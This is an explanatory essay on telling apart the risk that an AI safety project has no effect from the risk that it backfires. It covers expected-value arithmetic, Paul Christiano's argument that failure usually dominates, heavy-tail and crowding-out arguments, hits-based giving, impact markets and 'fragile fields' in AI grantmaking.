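# Backfire risk and failure risk in AI safety work

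## No effect and harm: two different risks

Failure risk is the chance that a project meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer changes nothing, as when researchers publish a method that no developer adopts, or a campaign for a law ends without one. Backfire risk is the chance that the project leaves AI more dangerous than it would have been otherwise. People who fund or choose such work tend to call both prospects "risky", but the difference matters because a failure wastes time and money, while one bad backfire can outweigh the benefits of several successes.

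AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Alignment, its best-known technical branch, is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large panel of researchers, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. AI governance covers the laws, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, divides research into clarifying the problems, finding out who could act on them and how, and recommending what those actors should do.

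A few cases come up repeatedly in arguments about backfire. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by using people's ratings of its answers as the reward. It makes models better behaved, but critics think it also sped up the industry. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular output, which might also help people build stronger models. Early regulation could restrain developers, or it could get in the way of better rules later. Schmied (2026) points out in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that AI safety activity contributed in varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three frontier AI companies (firms that build the most capable general-purpose models).

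### Worse than what?

Both definitions should compare a project's outcome with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had done the project, including what other people would have done instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same test to AI models in its entry for "marginal risk", which counts only the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

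If a safety team publishes a training method and AI becomes more dangerous over the next two years, that doesn't show the method backfired. The method may have had nothing to do with it, or another team may have been a month away from publishing the same thing. A project can also backfire without producing anything that looks harmful. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives an example in an interview excerpted in Anthony DiGiovanni's collection *Quotes*. People get excited about an alignment technique that doesn't work, and the only harm is that they try it instead of another approach that would have worked.

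A project can succeed by every visible measure and still count as a failure. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach*, a guide from a group of charitable funds, includes the question of how likely it is that someone else would have paid for a project anyway. If the answer is "almost certain", the grant has changed little, however well the project goes.

A failed project can use up money that might have funded something better without harming anyone. If that lost opportunity counted as harm, every mediocre project would backfire, and the term would no longer be useful. It is clearer to first ask how much better or worse things are with the project than without it, and then compare that value with the value of the best alternative use of the money, which is what EA Funds means by opportunity cost.

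Calling a project a success or a backfire also requires specifying which outcome matters. Schmied lists the possibility that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, and adds that many safety projects make human takeover relatively more likely. For example, a project might make AI systems easier to control, which would make it harder for them to seize power but easier for a small group of people to do so. Someone who cares only about preventing AI takeover would call this a success, while someone who fears dictatorship more would call it a backfire, even if they agree on all the facts.

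Downside risk, a broader term that often comes up in the same discussions, is the possibility of a bad effect from something that is good overall, or that people intended or expected to be good. A downside effect is that harm once it has happened. It is typically unintended, though the person acting may have foreseen it. For published research, the usual worry is an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. A downside effect doesn't have to outweigh the good. If a safety paper also helps developers build more capable systems, that is a downside effect, but the paper backfires only if the harm is larger than the benefit. Saying that a project has downsides is therefore a much weaker criticism than saying it has backfired, and it applies to almost any ambitious project.

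### High variance, high risk and harm

Schmied's list also uses "high-variance" loosely. He calls governance work "obviously high-variance" because bad regulation can easily make things worse. He then adds conflict between great powers, political polarisation, and a dilemma over power, since concentrating it raises the risk of authoritarian rule while dispersing it raises the risk of misuse. These are all harms, but variance measures how widely the possible results spread around their average, and a project can have high variance without being able to hurt anybody.

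Schmied's title makes clear what he means by "high-risk". Someone who picks up the label without his reason for it may misread it, because donors mostly use "high-risk" for a bet that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a lot. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement (which has funded much AI safety work), is typical. It uses venture capital as a model to argue that donors should accept that some grants will fail. The best-performing funds lose money on about 40% of their deals and get 90% of their returns from roughly a fifth of their deals.

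Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, gives similar advice to people who have grown rich on AI shares. He calculates that a donor who makes five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big hit, has an 82% chance of getting none. Near the end, he separates "failures" from "mistakes". A donor who expects 65% of grants to fail needn't worry if they do, but has something to learn if 65% turn out to have done more harm than good or to have had a fraud for a founder. The distinction is roughly right, but he makes it after all his advice on how much risk to take, and that advice would look different if the distinction came first.

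One reader of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* explained in a comment why the business analogy fails. Shares in a limited liability company generally won't be worth less than nothing to their owners, even if the company does a lot of damage, because the damage falls on other people. A philanthropist is supposed to care about those people, so a project that harms them can have negative value. The commenter makes the same complaint about prospecting for gold, a favourite metaphor among these donors, because a prospector can't find a negative amount of gold, whereas a badly chosen project can make a global catastrophe more likely.

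Policy writing has a version of the same gap. In its glossary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments that must decide before the science is clear. Acting early risks "ineffective or unnecessary regulations", while waiting risks leaving serious harms without safeguards. The entry leaves out the risk that a rule makes the danger worse. Glossary entries have to be short, but a reader who took this one as complete would conclude that the worst an early AI law can do is waste effort.

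### The arithmetic

The usual tool for comparing uncertain projects is expected value: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up. EA Funds illustrates it with two bets, a 1% chance of $100,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both are worth $1,000 on average. Neither bet can lose money, though, so the illustration covers failure and leaves out harm. (The same guide does say elsewhere that bad indirect effects may outweigh good direct ones, and that such a grant probably shouldn't go ahead.)

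To get harm in, split the probabilities in two. Let q be the chance that the project has any effect at all, so that failure risk is 1 − q. Let s be the chance that the effect is good, given that there is one. Call the size of the gain G and the size of the harm H. Then

EV = q[sG − (1 − s)H].

Real projects have more than three possible results, but the formula still holds exactly if G is the average gain when the project helps and H is the average harm when it hurts. These averages can mislead. If 99 out of 100 harmful outcomes have size 1 and the other has size 1,000, H is about 11, and nearly all of it comes from one outcome unlike anything most people assessing the project will have seen.

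Failure risk enters only through q, which multiplies everything in the bracket. A low q can bring the expected value close to zero but can't change its sign, which depends only on the bracket. The bracket is positive when s is greater than H/(G + H). That threshold is 50% if the gain and harm are the same size, and 75% if the harm is three times the gain.

When the bracket is negative, the project does harm on average, so it is better for it to fail. More money, better staff and wider adoption all raise q, which increases the expected harm. A high chance of having no effect therefore counts against a project only if the project would do good on average.

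Setting G = H gives the simplest version:

EV = qG(2s − 1).

At odds of 60/40 the last factor is 0.2, and at 51/49 it is 0.02. Moving from 60/40 to 51/49 therefore reduces the product as much as a tenfold fall in q, say from a 10% chance of mattering to a 1% chance. Yet nine percentage points is a small gap between two people's guesses about something this hard to observe (Karnofsky, for one, thinks the true odds are worse than 51/49).

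Whether harm dominates in practice depends heavily on H. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, built a calculator with default values for a large project to reduce the risk of extinction from misaligned AI. A commenter quotes these values under *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a post that urges people to judge research plans partly by how uncertain the sign of their impact is. The defaults are a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, with the harm set at 30% of the size of the gain. In the formula, q is 0.027, s is 0.7 and H is 0.3G, which gives an expected value of about 1.6% of G. Failure accounts for nearly all of the loss, since the expected value would be only about 1.9% of G even without the harm term, and including that term lowers it by about an eighth.

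If q and s stay the same but the harm H is set equal to the gain G, the expected value drops to about 1.1% of G. If H is more than about 2.3 times G, the project is worse than doing nothing. The defaults are placeholders that users can change, and the commenter doesn't think the exact outputs mean much. They aren't evidence that harm is a minor matter, but they show that someone who has settled on q and s without considering H doesn't yet know whether to fund the project.

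### Two projects with the same average and the same spread

Suppose two projects are measured in arbitrary units of good. Project A has a 5% chance of achieving +100 and otherwise does nothing. Project B always has some effect, with a 60% chance of +22.8 and a 40% chance of −21.7.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mattering (q) | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of helping, given an effect (s) | 100% | 60% |
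| Expected value | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Expected value if the chance of success halves | 2.5 | −8.35 |
| Semi-deviation below zero | 0 | 13.7 |

The two bets have the same variance, and therefore the same standard deviation, so if one is "high-variance", the other is too. A funder who looked only at average and spread would have no reason to prefer either.

A and B differ in what happens when the estimates turn out to be wrong. If A's chance of success is halved to 2.5%, it is still worth 2.5. The money might have been better spent elsewhere, but A does no damage. B's value becomes negative if its chance of success drops below about 49%, and at half the original figure it is worth −8.35. If the estimates were far too optimistic, funding ten projects like A would waste ten grants, while funding ten like B would probably leave the world worse off than if the funder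 had kept the money.

The comparison isn't wholly in A's favour. An error of five percentage points wipes out A's value, while B can withstand an error of eleven. Small probabilities are also hard to tell apart, so a funder may estimate a 5% chance when the true chance is 0.1%. But A's value can't fall below zero, however wrong the estimate is.

Finance has a measure that does separate them, called semi-deviation. It counts only results below a chosen target, and is the square root of the average squared shortfall across all possible results. With the target at zero, A scores 0 and B scores 13.7. But investors often set the target at the expected return, and then A's most likely result, no effect, also counts as a shortfall. "Downside risk" in the investor's sense can therefore include having no effect as well as doing harm.

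### Three meanings of "sign uncertainty"

People who worry about backfire often say that the sign of a project's effect (positive or negative) is uncertain. They may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes they mean the chance that the project will prove harmful in hindsight, which is 40% for B. Choosing B could still be a good decision, just as a sound medical operation can go badly for a particular patient. Choosing projects carefully will not eliminate this risk.

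Sometimes they mean that the expected value is negative, which depends on the size of the possible outcomes as well as their odds. A project with a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −100 will very likely help, but its expected value is −1. A project with a 30% chance of +100 and a 70% chance of −10 will more likely than not do harm, but its expected value is +23. Judging these projects only by whether they are more likely to help or to hurt gets the sign of the expected value wrong in both cases.

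And sometimes they mean doubt about the estimate itself. Schmied gives "maybe 60%" for AI safety work having been net positive so far, but he holds that figure "with very low credal resilience", meaning a decent argument could change it a lot. The 60% belongs to the hindsight sense, while the remark about resilience describes how firmly he believes it. Neither settles whether the expected value is positive, because he doesn't give sizes for the gain and the harm. If the harm would be one and a half times the gain, a 60% chance of net benefit would give an expected value of zero.

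Uncertainty about a project's chance of success should matter less than one might expect to a funder willing to average over it. Suppose a funder can't tell whether B's chance of helping is 45% or 75%, and finds the two equally likely. The average is 60%, so the expected value is still 5. The uncertainty does change the value of finding out more. If the funder could learn the true figure before deciding, they would fund B only at 75%, and being able to decline at 45% adds about 0.8 to the value of the choice. Learning A's true chance of success would add nothing, because A is worth funding whether that chance is 1% or 9%, as long as it costs little and displaces nothing better.

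Other people refuse to average because they see no basis for treating the two figures as equally likely. They hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities with none favoured over the others. If B's chance of helping is anywhere from 40% to 70%, its expected value runs from −3.9 to about +9.5, so for them it has no definite sign. DiGiovanni takes roughly this position on projects to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. He doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to call such a project positive or negative without making an arbitrary choice. Project A would avoid this problem, since its expected value is positive at any chance of success above zero. But that is only because A is defined as unable to do harm, and DiGiovanni also argues that an assessment should allow for downsides nobody has thought of yet. If he is right about that, a real project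 that looks like A may be a B whose harms haven't been identified.

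## The view that most safety work risks having no effect

In 2021, someone in the online question-and-answer thread *AMA* asked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to imagine looking back from 100 years in the future, finding that his research had clearly made things worse, and explaining why. Christiano suggested five explanations. He added that he thought that for people making a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is typically much more important than the chance that it is net bad. He thinks the average project in the world, by contrast, does quite a lot of harm relative to its benefits.

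### Why large accidents should be rare

Christiano's main reason is that changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort. Safety researchers put their effort into making AI safer, so any large effect they have is more likely to be the one they intended. To cancel out the benefit, they would have to accidentally cause harm about as large as the benefit they are struggling to achieve. He thinks people who expect this are often making a "huge quantitative error", though he isn't sure exactly where he and they disagree.

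Christiano had made a related point in an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he said that not many things can make the world irreversibly worse. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises the reasoning as follows. There can't be many things that each remove 10% of the future's expected value, or there would be no value left. Twenty independent ones would leave about 12% of it, and fifty would leave about half of one per cent. So before looking at the details, one should doubt that any particular thing is that harmful. Christiano was talking about the danger from AI itself, but the same doubt applies to a single safety project. On its own, this doubt counts against huge successes as much as huge harms. It supports his view of safety work only when combined with the point about effort, because people are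 trying to bring about the successes and not the harms.

He also guesses that about half of well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight, but he is referring to butterfly effects, the endless unforeseeable consequences of any action. Suppose a project's foreseeable effect is +1, and its unforeseeable effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The project then has a 49.6% chance of doing harm, but its expected value is still +1. Any other use of the money would also have random effects, so they give no reason to prefer one project to another. This assumes that the unforeseen effects average out to zero, which DiGiovanni, who wants assessments to allow for downsides nobody has thought of, would not accept without argument.

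The example also shows that "no effect" can't be taken literally, since every project changes something. Christiano presumably means that the work makes no difference of the kind anyone could have predicted, and q, the chance of mattering, has to be read the same way.

### The argument from shares

The best-known worry about technical safety research is capability spillover, which happens when research meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable. Christiano responds that he isn't trying to advance AI, and that even if he worked on it full-time, he would be a small part of that effort. He says he is a much larger part of the work that people would regret losing if AI arrived sooner.

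The comparison works because, on this view, faster progress is bad mainly for what it leaves too little time to do. The cost of spillover can therefore be counted in lost safety work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from a few years ago, put the number of researchers advancing AI at perhaps 100,000 and the number working on alignment at 300. Suppose an alignment researcher works for a year and, as a side effect, advances AI as much as one of the 100,000 would. AI then arrives about five minutes sooner. Each of the 300 alignment researchers loses five minutes, or about 26 hours between them, and in return the field has gained a year of work. In general,

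gain / loss = C / (kS),

where C is the number of people advancing AI, S is the number making it safer, and k is the researcher's accidental contribution to capabilities as a multiple of what an ordinary capabilities researcher contributes. With k = 1, the gain is 333 times the loss.

The imbalance remains, though these headcounts are old. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reckons that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, 2026).

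The reassuring ratio of 333 to 1 depends on every year of alignment work being useful. If only 5% of that work helps while all of it has spillover, the ratio drops to about 17 to 1. A project that does nothing for safety can still speed up AI, so a high chance of achieving nothing useful also makes backfire more likely. Christiano accepts something close to this. He is comfortable with the trade-off unless alignment work isn't helping much, in which case he says he would have more important reasons not to do it.

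Another participant in the thread in effect questioned the value of k. The case for safety research assumes that safety researchers are right about some important features of AI development that the rest of the field gets wrong. If they are, their accidental contribution to capabilities might match that of a much larger group. The participant added that Christiano sometimes overestimates how obvious things are to other machine learning researchers. If each safety researcher counts for ten ordinary ones, the ratio of 17 becomes 1.7. If the lost time also does society equal harm in other ways, such as by giving governments less time to prepare, the ratio falls below 1. These multipliers are invented but not absurd, and together they eliminate a margin that looked very large.

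The participant still thought Christiano's overall point stood, and there are reasons to keep k low. Someone can be right about the dangers of AI without knowing anything useful about how to build it. Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano guesses that about half of the remaining progress towards human-level AI will come from better hardware, and he suspects that most new algorithmic ideas multiply the gains from hardware. If so, one leaked insight speeds up progress only a little. Critics think the accidental contribution was large in the case of RLHF, which Christiano counts among the work he is proudest of.

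More seriously, the argument from shares answers only one of the five harms Christiano listed, the one he ranked least plausible. He ranked crowding out first, meaning that other people might have done better alignment work, or more of it, if his hadn't been in the way. Second was persuading people of things that turn out to be wrong. If he is 80% confident of a view and wins people over to it, there is a 20% chance that he has misled them. He also thought he might give irresponsible projects social cover, or make people less worried about alignment than they should be. The safety field's small size relative to the AI industry makes spillover look negligible, but it makes crowding out more likely, because one person can account for a large share of a small field.

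### Power, other people's plans and biosecurity

Christiano expects different numbers for projects that seek political power or influence, undermine other people's plans, or set out to hurt people. This fits his point that large harms seldom happen without effort, since people in a struggle for power work hard for outcomes that others regard as harmful. He is also sympathetic to extreme caution in biosecurity, the effort to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, because making things worse there seems easier than making them better.

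Christiano places his own research outside these exceptions, and doesn't think they are what people in effective altruism mostly worry about. But early regulation and the founding of AI companies are hard to exclude. A campaign for an AI law usually aims to stop some company from doing what it planned, and the founder of a frontier AI company seeks influence over an industry. Christiano nevertheless says people exaggerate the side effects of policy work. That may be right for a research paper on policy options, but it is harder to defend for a political campaign.

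Daniel Filan, who replied to him in the thread, was uneasy about the whole domain. He pointed out that the field of AI began as something a person trying to do good might start, because intelligence is good and there were useful tasks to be done, but that it also had a serious chance of being very bad for the world. Filan thinks safety projects resemble the early field of AI, so people should watch for the same thing happening again.

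Filan's example is weaker evidence against Christiano's claim than it first appears, because AI reached its current state through decades of deliberate work by many people, and Christiano's claim is about what one person or project can do by accident. Filan's warning applies more strongly to large efforts, such as a research programme with thousands of people or a funder that pays for much of a field.

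### Hits-based giving

Philanthropists have reached a similar tolerance of failure by another route. In 2016 Karnofsky committed Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to "hits-based giving", which means backing projects that may well fail in the hope that a few enormous successes will make up for the rest. Its *Hits-Based Giving* explains the idea with two hypothetical $1 million grants that have the same expected value: one is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

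One argument for leaning towards long shots is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded a new kind of agricultural research that started the Green Revolution, which people now credit with saving about a billion lives. One grant like that would make up for many failures. Another argument is that other funders tend to neglect long shots, since an idea with strong evidence and wide appeal has probably been funded already.

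One example from AI safety is a $250,000 grant that Alexander Berger describes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It was made in 2019 to a student side project that became the research training programme MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the grant had an effect, but we can't tell from a count of jobs whether the effect was good, because that depends on what the alumni's work does.

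The calculation behind hits-based giving assumes that a failed grant loses only the money spent on it. Peter Wildeford (2016) made this assumption explicit in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, describing the approach as one where 90% of grants have "zero impact". If the risky grant above instead caused 100 deaths whenever it failed, it would prevent 410 deaths on average rather than 500. At about 556 deaths per failure, its expected benefit would be zero. Because there are nine failures for every success, the expected gain disappears if each failure does one ninth as much harm as a success does good.

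EA Funds still uses the simple version. When it launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it told donors to expect little or nothing from most grants and an occasional "home run" that justifies the whole portfolio. It promised to fund projects quickly and tolerate failure. The launch post doesn't discuss what a harmful grant would mean for donors.

Coefficient Giving now acknowledges that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, such as a badly run advocacy campaign setting back its own cause. Its staff consider how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided, and look for projects whose worst case is "acceptable". This departs from the simple model, because a possible harm can now rule out a grant with a good average outcome. However, the funder doesn't say what counts as acceptable, and the disappointing bets it lists are all failures rather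 than backfires: gene-drive research that hasn't yet saved lives, pandemic policies that went mostly unfunded, and scientific projects that stalled or didn't advance their fields. Either its grants have rarely backfired, or backfires are harder to recognise and write about.

### How much attention harm gets in AI grantmaking

Filan agreed with Christiano that, for people who are thoughtful about doing good, not mattering is a more important possibility than doing harm. But he argued that these people already put far more effort into making sure their work matters, so an occasional reminder about harm seems appropriate. The two positions are compatible, because failure can be the larger problem overall even when an extra hour spent looking for harms is worth more than an extra hour spent improving the odds of success.

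Coefficient Giving is the obvious test of whether Filan's description holds for funders. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that it made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, another large funder.

Early that year, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. It told people to have a low bar for applying. Applicants who passed the first stage had to send research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of how they were organised. These and a short video call would usually be enough for small grants, while larger ones would involve more discussion of the funder's biggest concerns.

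One criterion in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, is whether applicants have identified "significant potential failure modes and downside risks" and can tell which ones matter most. The funder doesn't expect projects to be free of risk, and it discourages long lists of everything that could go wrong. The criterion covers harm but groups it with failure, and the first round of selection concentrates on three others: the project's strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record and the applicant's judgement. That order makes sense if most proposals are more likely to be useless than dangerous, but a persuasive applicant with a good record and a harmful plan would easily get through the first round.

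Berger's letter describes a broader safeguard. Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its money and supports work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". Applied strictly, this standard would exclude a project that helps if AI develops slowly but does damage if it develops fast, though it would still allow a long shot that is harmless in both cases.

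Since then the funder has become more worried about being too slow. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It says useful work can't wait because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The post discusses the downsides of delay at length but never mentions that a grant could do harm. If the main danger is useful work arriving too late, shorter investigations make sense, but they also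 leave less time to find out whether a project is one of Christiano's exceptions.

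## The view that harm can be as large as success

Christiano's case for worrying mostly about failure depends on the premise that people work hard to achieve successes but cause harm only by accident. On a rival view, if a few projects do enormous good, a few others may do enormous harm, and a funder who looks only for great successes may end up paying for a disaster.

The two views partly overlap. *The three peaks of the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the results of long-term projects as clustering around very good, very bad and zero. Some projects end up at zero because later events wipe out their achievements, for example when a movement gets 20% of the way to its goal and a global dictatorship then cracks down on it. The post adds that the good and bad clusters needn't be equally large or equally far from zero. Christiano could accept all of this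 and still think that, for well-meaning people, the cluster at zero matters more than the bad one.

### The heavy tail hypothesis

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values occur far more often than they would in a bell curve, as is true of wealth but not height. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that much of the appeal of effective altruism depends on what they call the heavy tail hypothesis, the claim that the best causes, interventions or charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a substantial part of all the good altruism does. If it is true, it makes sense to compare charities carefully, practise hits-based giving and distrust historical averages.

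Kokotajlo and Oprea think the usual reasons for believing in a heavy right tail also support a heavy left tail, where the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than useless or mildly harmful ones. They reconstruct three of those reasons: extreme examples, systematic studies and inefficient markets.

The extension is hardest to support with examples. A believer in the left tail needs cases where people tried to help and accidentally caused a catastrophe. Small groups have changed history for the worse. Without the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken a different form. But the conspirators set out to kill someone, which puts them among the exceptions Christiano already makes.

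Studies of effectiveness are least likely to include the worst projects, because researchers mostly evaluate programmes that somebody already thought promising and mostly check the outcome those programmes were aiming at. The market argument carries over best to harmful projects. Investors compete for profitable deals until few bargains remain, but donors don't compete in the same way to do good, so excellent opportunities can go unfunded. Harmful projects can similarly survive because the people they hurt usually aren't the ones funding them.

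### Crowding out, multiplication and the burden of proof

Kokotajlo and Oprea also offer three arguments of their own. One concerns projects with goals big enough to put them far out in the right tail. Someone else might have reached the same goal anyway, and starting the project might stop them, perhaps because a more competent team sees that someone is already working on it. If so, the harm is as large as the success would have been, because the world loses what the project was trying to achieve.

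Suppose a team has a 5% chance of solving a problem and a 20% chance of deterring a rival who would otherwise have worked on it independently. If the rival would have had a 10% chance of solving it, the team's arrival raises the overall chance of a solution from 10% to 12.6%. If the rival would have had a 30% chance, the team's arrival lowers the overall chance from 30% to 27.8%. The two effects cancel out when the rival's chance is about 21%.

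Crowding out is the strongest of the new arguments, because it requires no unusual accident and Christiano ranked it first among the ways his research might have done harm. But the loss can't be larger than the success would have been, and it occurs only if the project deters a capable rival who was about to start. A neglected field may have no such rival.

Another argument is that the good a project does is typically the product of many separate factors, such as how many people it reaches, how much it changes what they do and how long the change lasts. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail. If ten factors are each equally likely to double or halve the effect, the best 11 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations account for 38% of the total effect.

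Multiplying positive factors can't give a negative result, so the argument needs another factor that determines whether the project helps or does harm. If that factor is independent of the others, gains and harms have the same distribution of sizes. A project with a 60% chance of helping then has a 40% chance of doing harm, and the average gain G equals the average harm H in the formula for expected value.

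It is doubtful that the size of a project's effect is independent of whether the effect is good or bad, and the dependence could run in either direction. A campaign that visibly makes things worse tends to lose its staff and donors before it grows, which makes very large harms less common. But a project whose harm goes unnoticed can keep growing as if it were a success.

The burden-of-proof argument is that before anyone has researched a set of interventions, estimates of each one's effectiveness should range over many orders of magnitude, so anyone who wants to rule out extreme harm must supply the evidence. This is reasonable for a proposal nobody has examined, but the wide range reflects the assessor's ignorance, and a little research can narrow it a lot. The argument also doesn't establish how probable the extremes are. Christiano would say that someone who knows only that a project's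 founders mean well should expect it to have very little effect in either direction.

Together, the arguments make a good case that AI safety work could accidentally do great harm, and that nobody should assume the worst outcome is no effect. They don't show that such harms are as likely as large successes.

### When most members of a class do good

Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a class of interventions can be harmful on the whole even if almost every member of it does good. This matters to anyone who funds a type of project, such as policy campaigns or research fellowships. Kokotajlo and Oprea contrast their conclusion with an earlier claim by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, that the value of a class is roughly the value of its best member.

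If 499 of 500 grants of one type each do 2 units of good and the other does 2,000 units of harm, the total is −1,002. A funder who evaluated 50 of the grants at random would have a 90% chance of missing the harmful one, and would then report that every grant evaluated had helped. Adding one grant worth +3,000 would make the total positive, but the evaluation would probably miss that grant too. A record of modest successes is therefore weak evidence of whether a heavy-tailed class of grants does good or harm overall. Even if the class is harmful overall, a funder who could identify the one terrible grant in advance could safely fund the rest.

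Kokotajlo and Oprea add that if some projects are disastrous, preventing one is an excellent opportunity, and that stopping a harmful project, including one's own, may be the most good a person can do. This advice is awkward to apply to other people's projects, because Christiano expects activities such as undermining other people's plans to have a worse balance of harm and benefit than ordinary research.

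### Why a charity isn't a startup

The version of the argument best known among people who run and fund projects comes from Kulveit's *How x-risk projects are different from startups* (2019). Kulveit observes that most startups fail, but that a failed startup usually can't end up much below zero. Venture capitalists can therefore look for "unicorns", startups worth over a billion dollars, without worrying about what Kulveit calls "anti-unicorns". A project that aims to influence the long-term future has no such limit on its downside, and even a small team can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than itself.

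Jonas Vollmer, who had given a talk on accidental harm the year before, added in a comment that plenty of startups hurt their customers or third parties, or draw people and money away from something more useful.

Kulveit also argues that the most harmful projects may be those in which a competent team achieves what it planned and changes the world in a way that is wrong, but not obviously wrong. In one of his hypothetical examples, a team competent enough to get a meeting with a major international regulator persuades it to certify AI systems as safe before the basic research exists, which would create a false sense of security.

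This view undermines two habits borrowed from venture capital. One is to judge mainly whether a team can carry out its plan. Competence raises q, the chance that a project has any effect, but it may do little for s, the chance that the effect is good. The other is to try many things and see what works. Suppose that of 100 applicants, five would each do 100 units of good, four would each do 100 units of harm, and the rest would have no effect. Funding everyone yields a net 100 units of good. Screening out two of the harmful projects raises the total to 300, but also rejecting two of the good ones brings it back to 100.

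A third habit is to look for good projects that other funders have missed. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warns that there is sometimes a reason why a fairly well-known project lacks money. He volunteers for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety work. A new donor may mistake an unfunded project for a neglected long shot when other funders have already looked at it and said no.

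Some AI safety funders have adopted this view. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund draws the same contrast with venture capital and says it tries to screen out grants that are too likely to cause large harm. It is particularly worried about work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes dangerous AI look safe, which it calls "safety-washing".

### Impact markets

The lack of a limit on how much harm a project can do causes the most trouble in a scheme that borrows investors as well as their methods. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022) describes such a scheme, in which charity founders sell shares in a project to investors who hope to profit. If the project succeeds, a foundation or other altruistic buyer pays the investors for its impact. The foundation then only has to judge what has already happened, while the investors have to predict it.

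Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, point out that investors share in a project's gains but not its harms, because shares in an extremely harmful project end up worth nothing, just like shares in a project that had no effect. If a project has a 10% chance of producing a benefit that someone will buy for $1 million, its shares are worth about $100,000 today, even if everyone agrees that the possible harm in the other 90% of cases makes the project a bad idea. Betting against the shares doesn't help, because anyone who sells them short below that price loses money on average.

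One proposed remedy is for the final buyers to pay no more than the project's expected value when it began. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt buyers would all follow this rule. Some will pay for results they like, and the most generous buyer sets the price, even if the others are prudent. Hindsight also makes a reckless project that turned out well look like a better bet than it was. They note that ordinary grantmaking already has part of this problem, since a project needs only one willing funder, but think markets make it much worse.

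Readers of the post suggested making founders put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm, or buy insurance against it. Both ideas would give investors a reason to care about the worst outcomes. But a rival market could attract business by asking for no deposit, and somebody would still have to estimate the harm. A more basic obstacle for the projects Kulveit has in mind is that no deposit or insurance fund could cover a global catastrophe.

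The team then building such a market replied that it had spent most of a year thinking about the downsides, and that prize contests already reward results in much the same way. This is a fair defence of markets in bed nets or textbooks, but a weaker one for AI safety, the area that most worried Ofer and Cotton-Barratt. A buyer there may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether a project helped.

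### Fragile fields

The careers charity 80,000 Hours compares how exposed different areas are to large accidental harm in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide that Wiblin and Lempel first published in 2018. It regards global health as relatively safe, because the field is large and established and success is often measurable. It considers work to reduce the risk of human extinction more dangerous, and writes that AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends.

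The guide calls such areas fragile fields. They tend to be new, with no settled reputation or direction. People working in them can't easily tell whether they are succeeding, and experts disagree. Opponents may use one group's mistakes against the whole field, and sensitive information can do damage if it spreads. AI governance has most of these features.

80,000 Hours then lists six ways to do harm, from the most to the least obvious:

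1. Making a mistake through lack of skill or judgement, such as publicising a danger and so drawing it to the attention of people who would exploit it.
2. Damaging the reputation of the whole field.
3. Diverting money, staff or attention from something better.
4. Locking in a poor choice. 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) when it was new, and many people still think this is its main advice.
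5. Crowding out other people. The charity believes its own start delayed similar projects.
6. Making coordination harder, since every newcomer takes up other people's time and trust is harder to maintain in a larger group.

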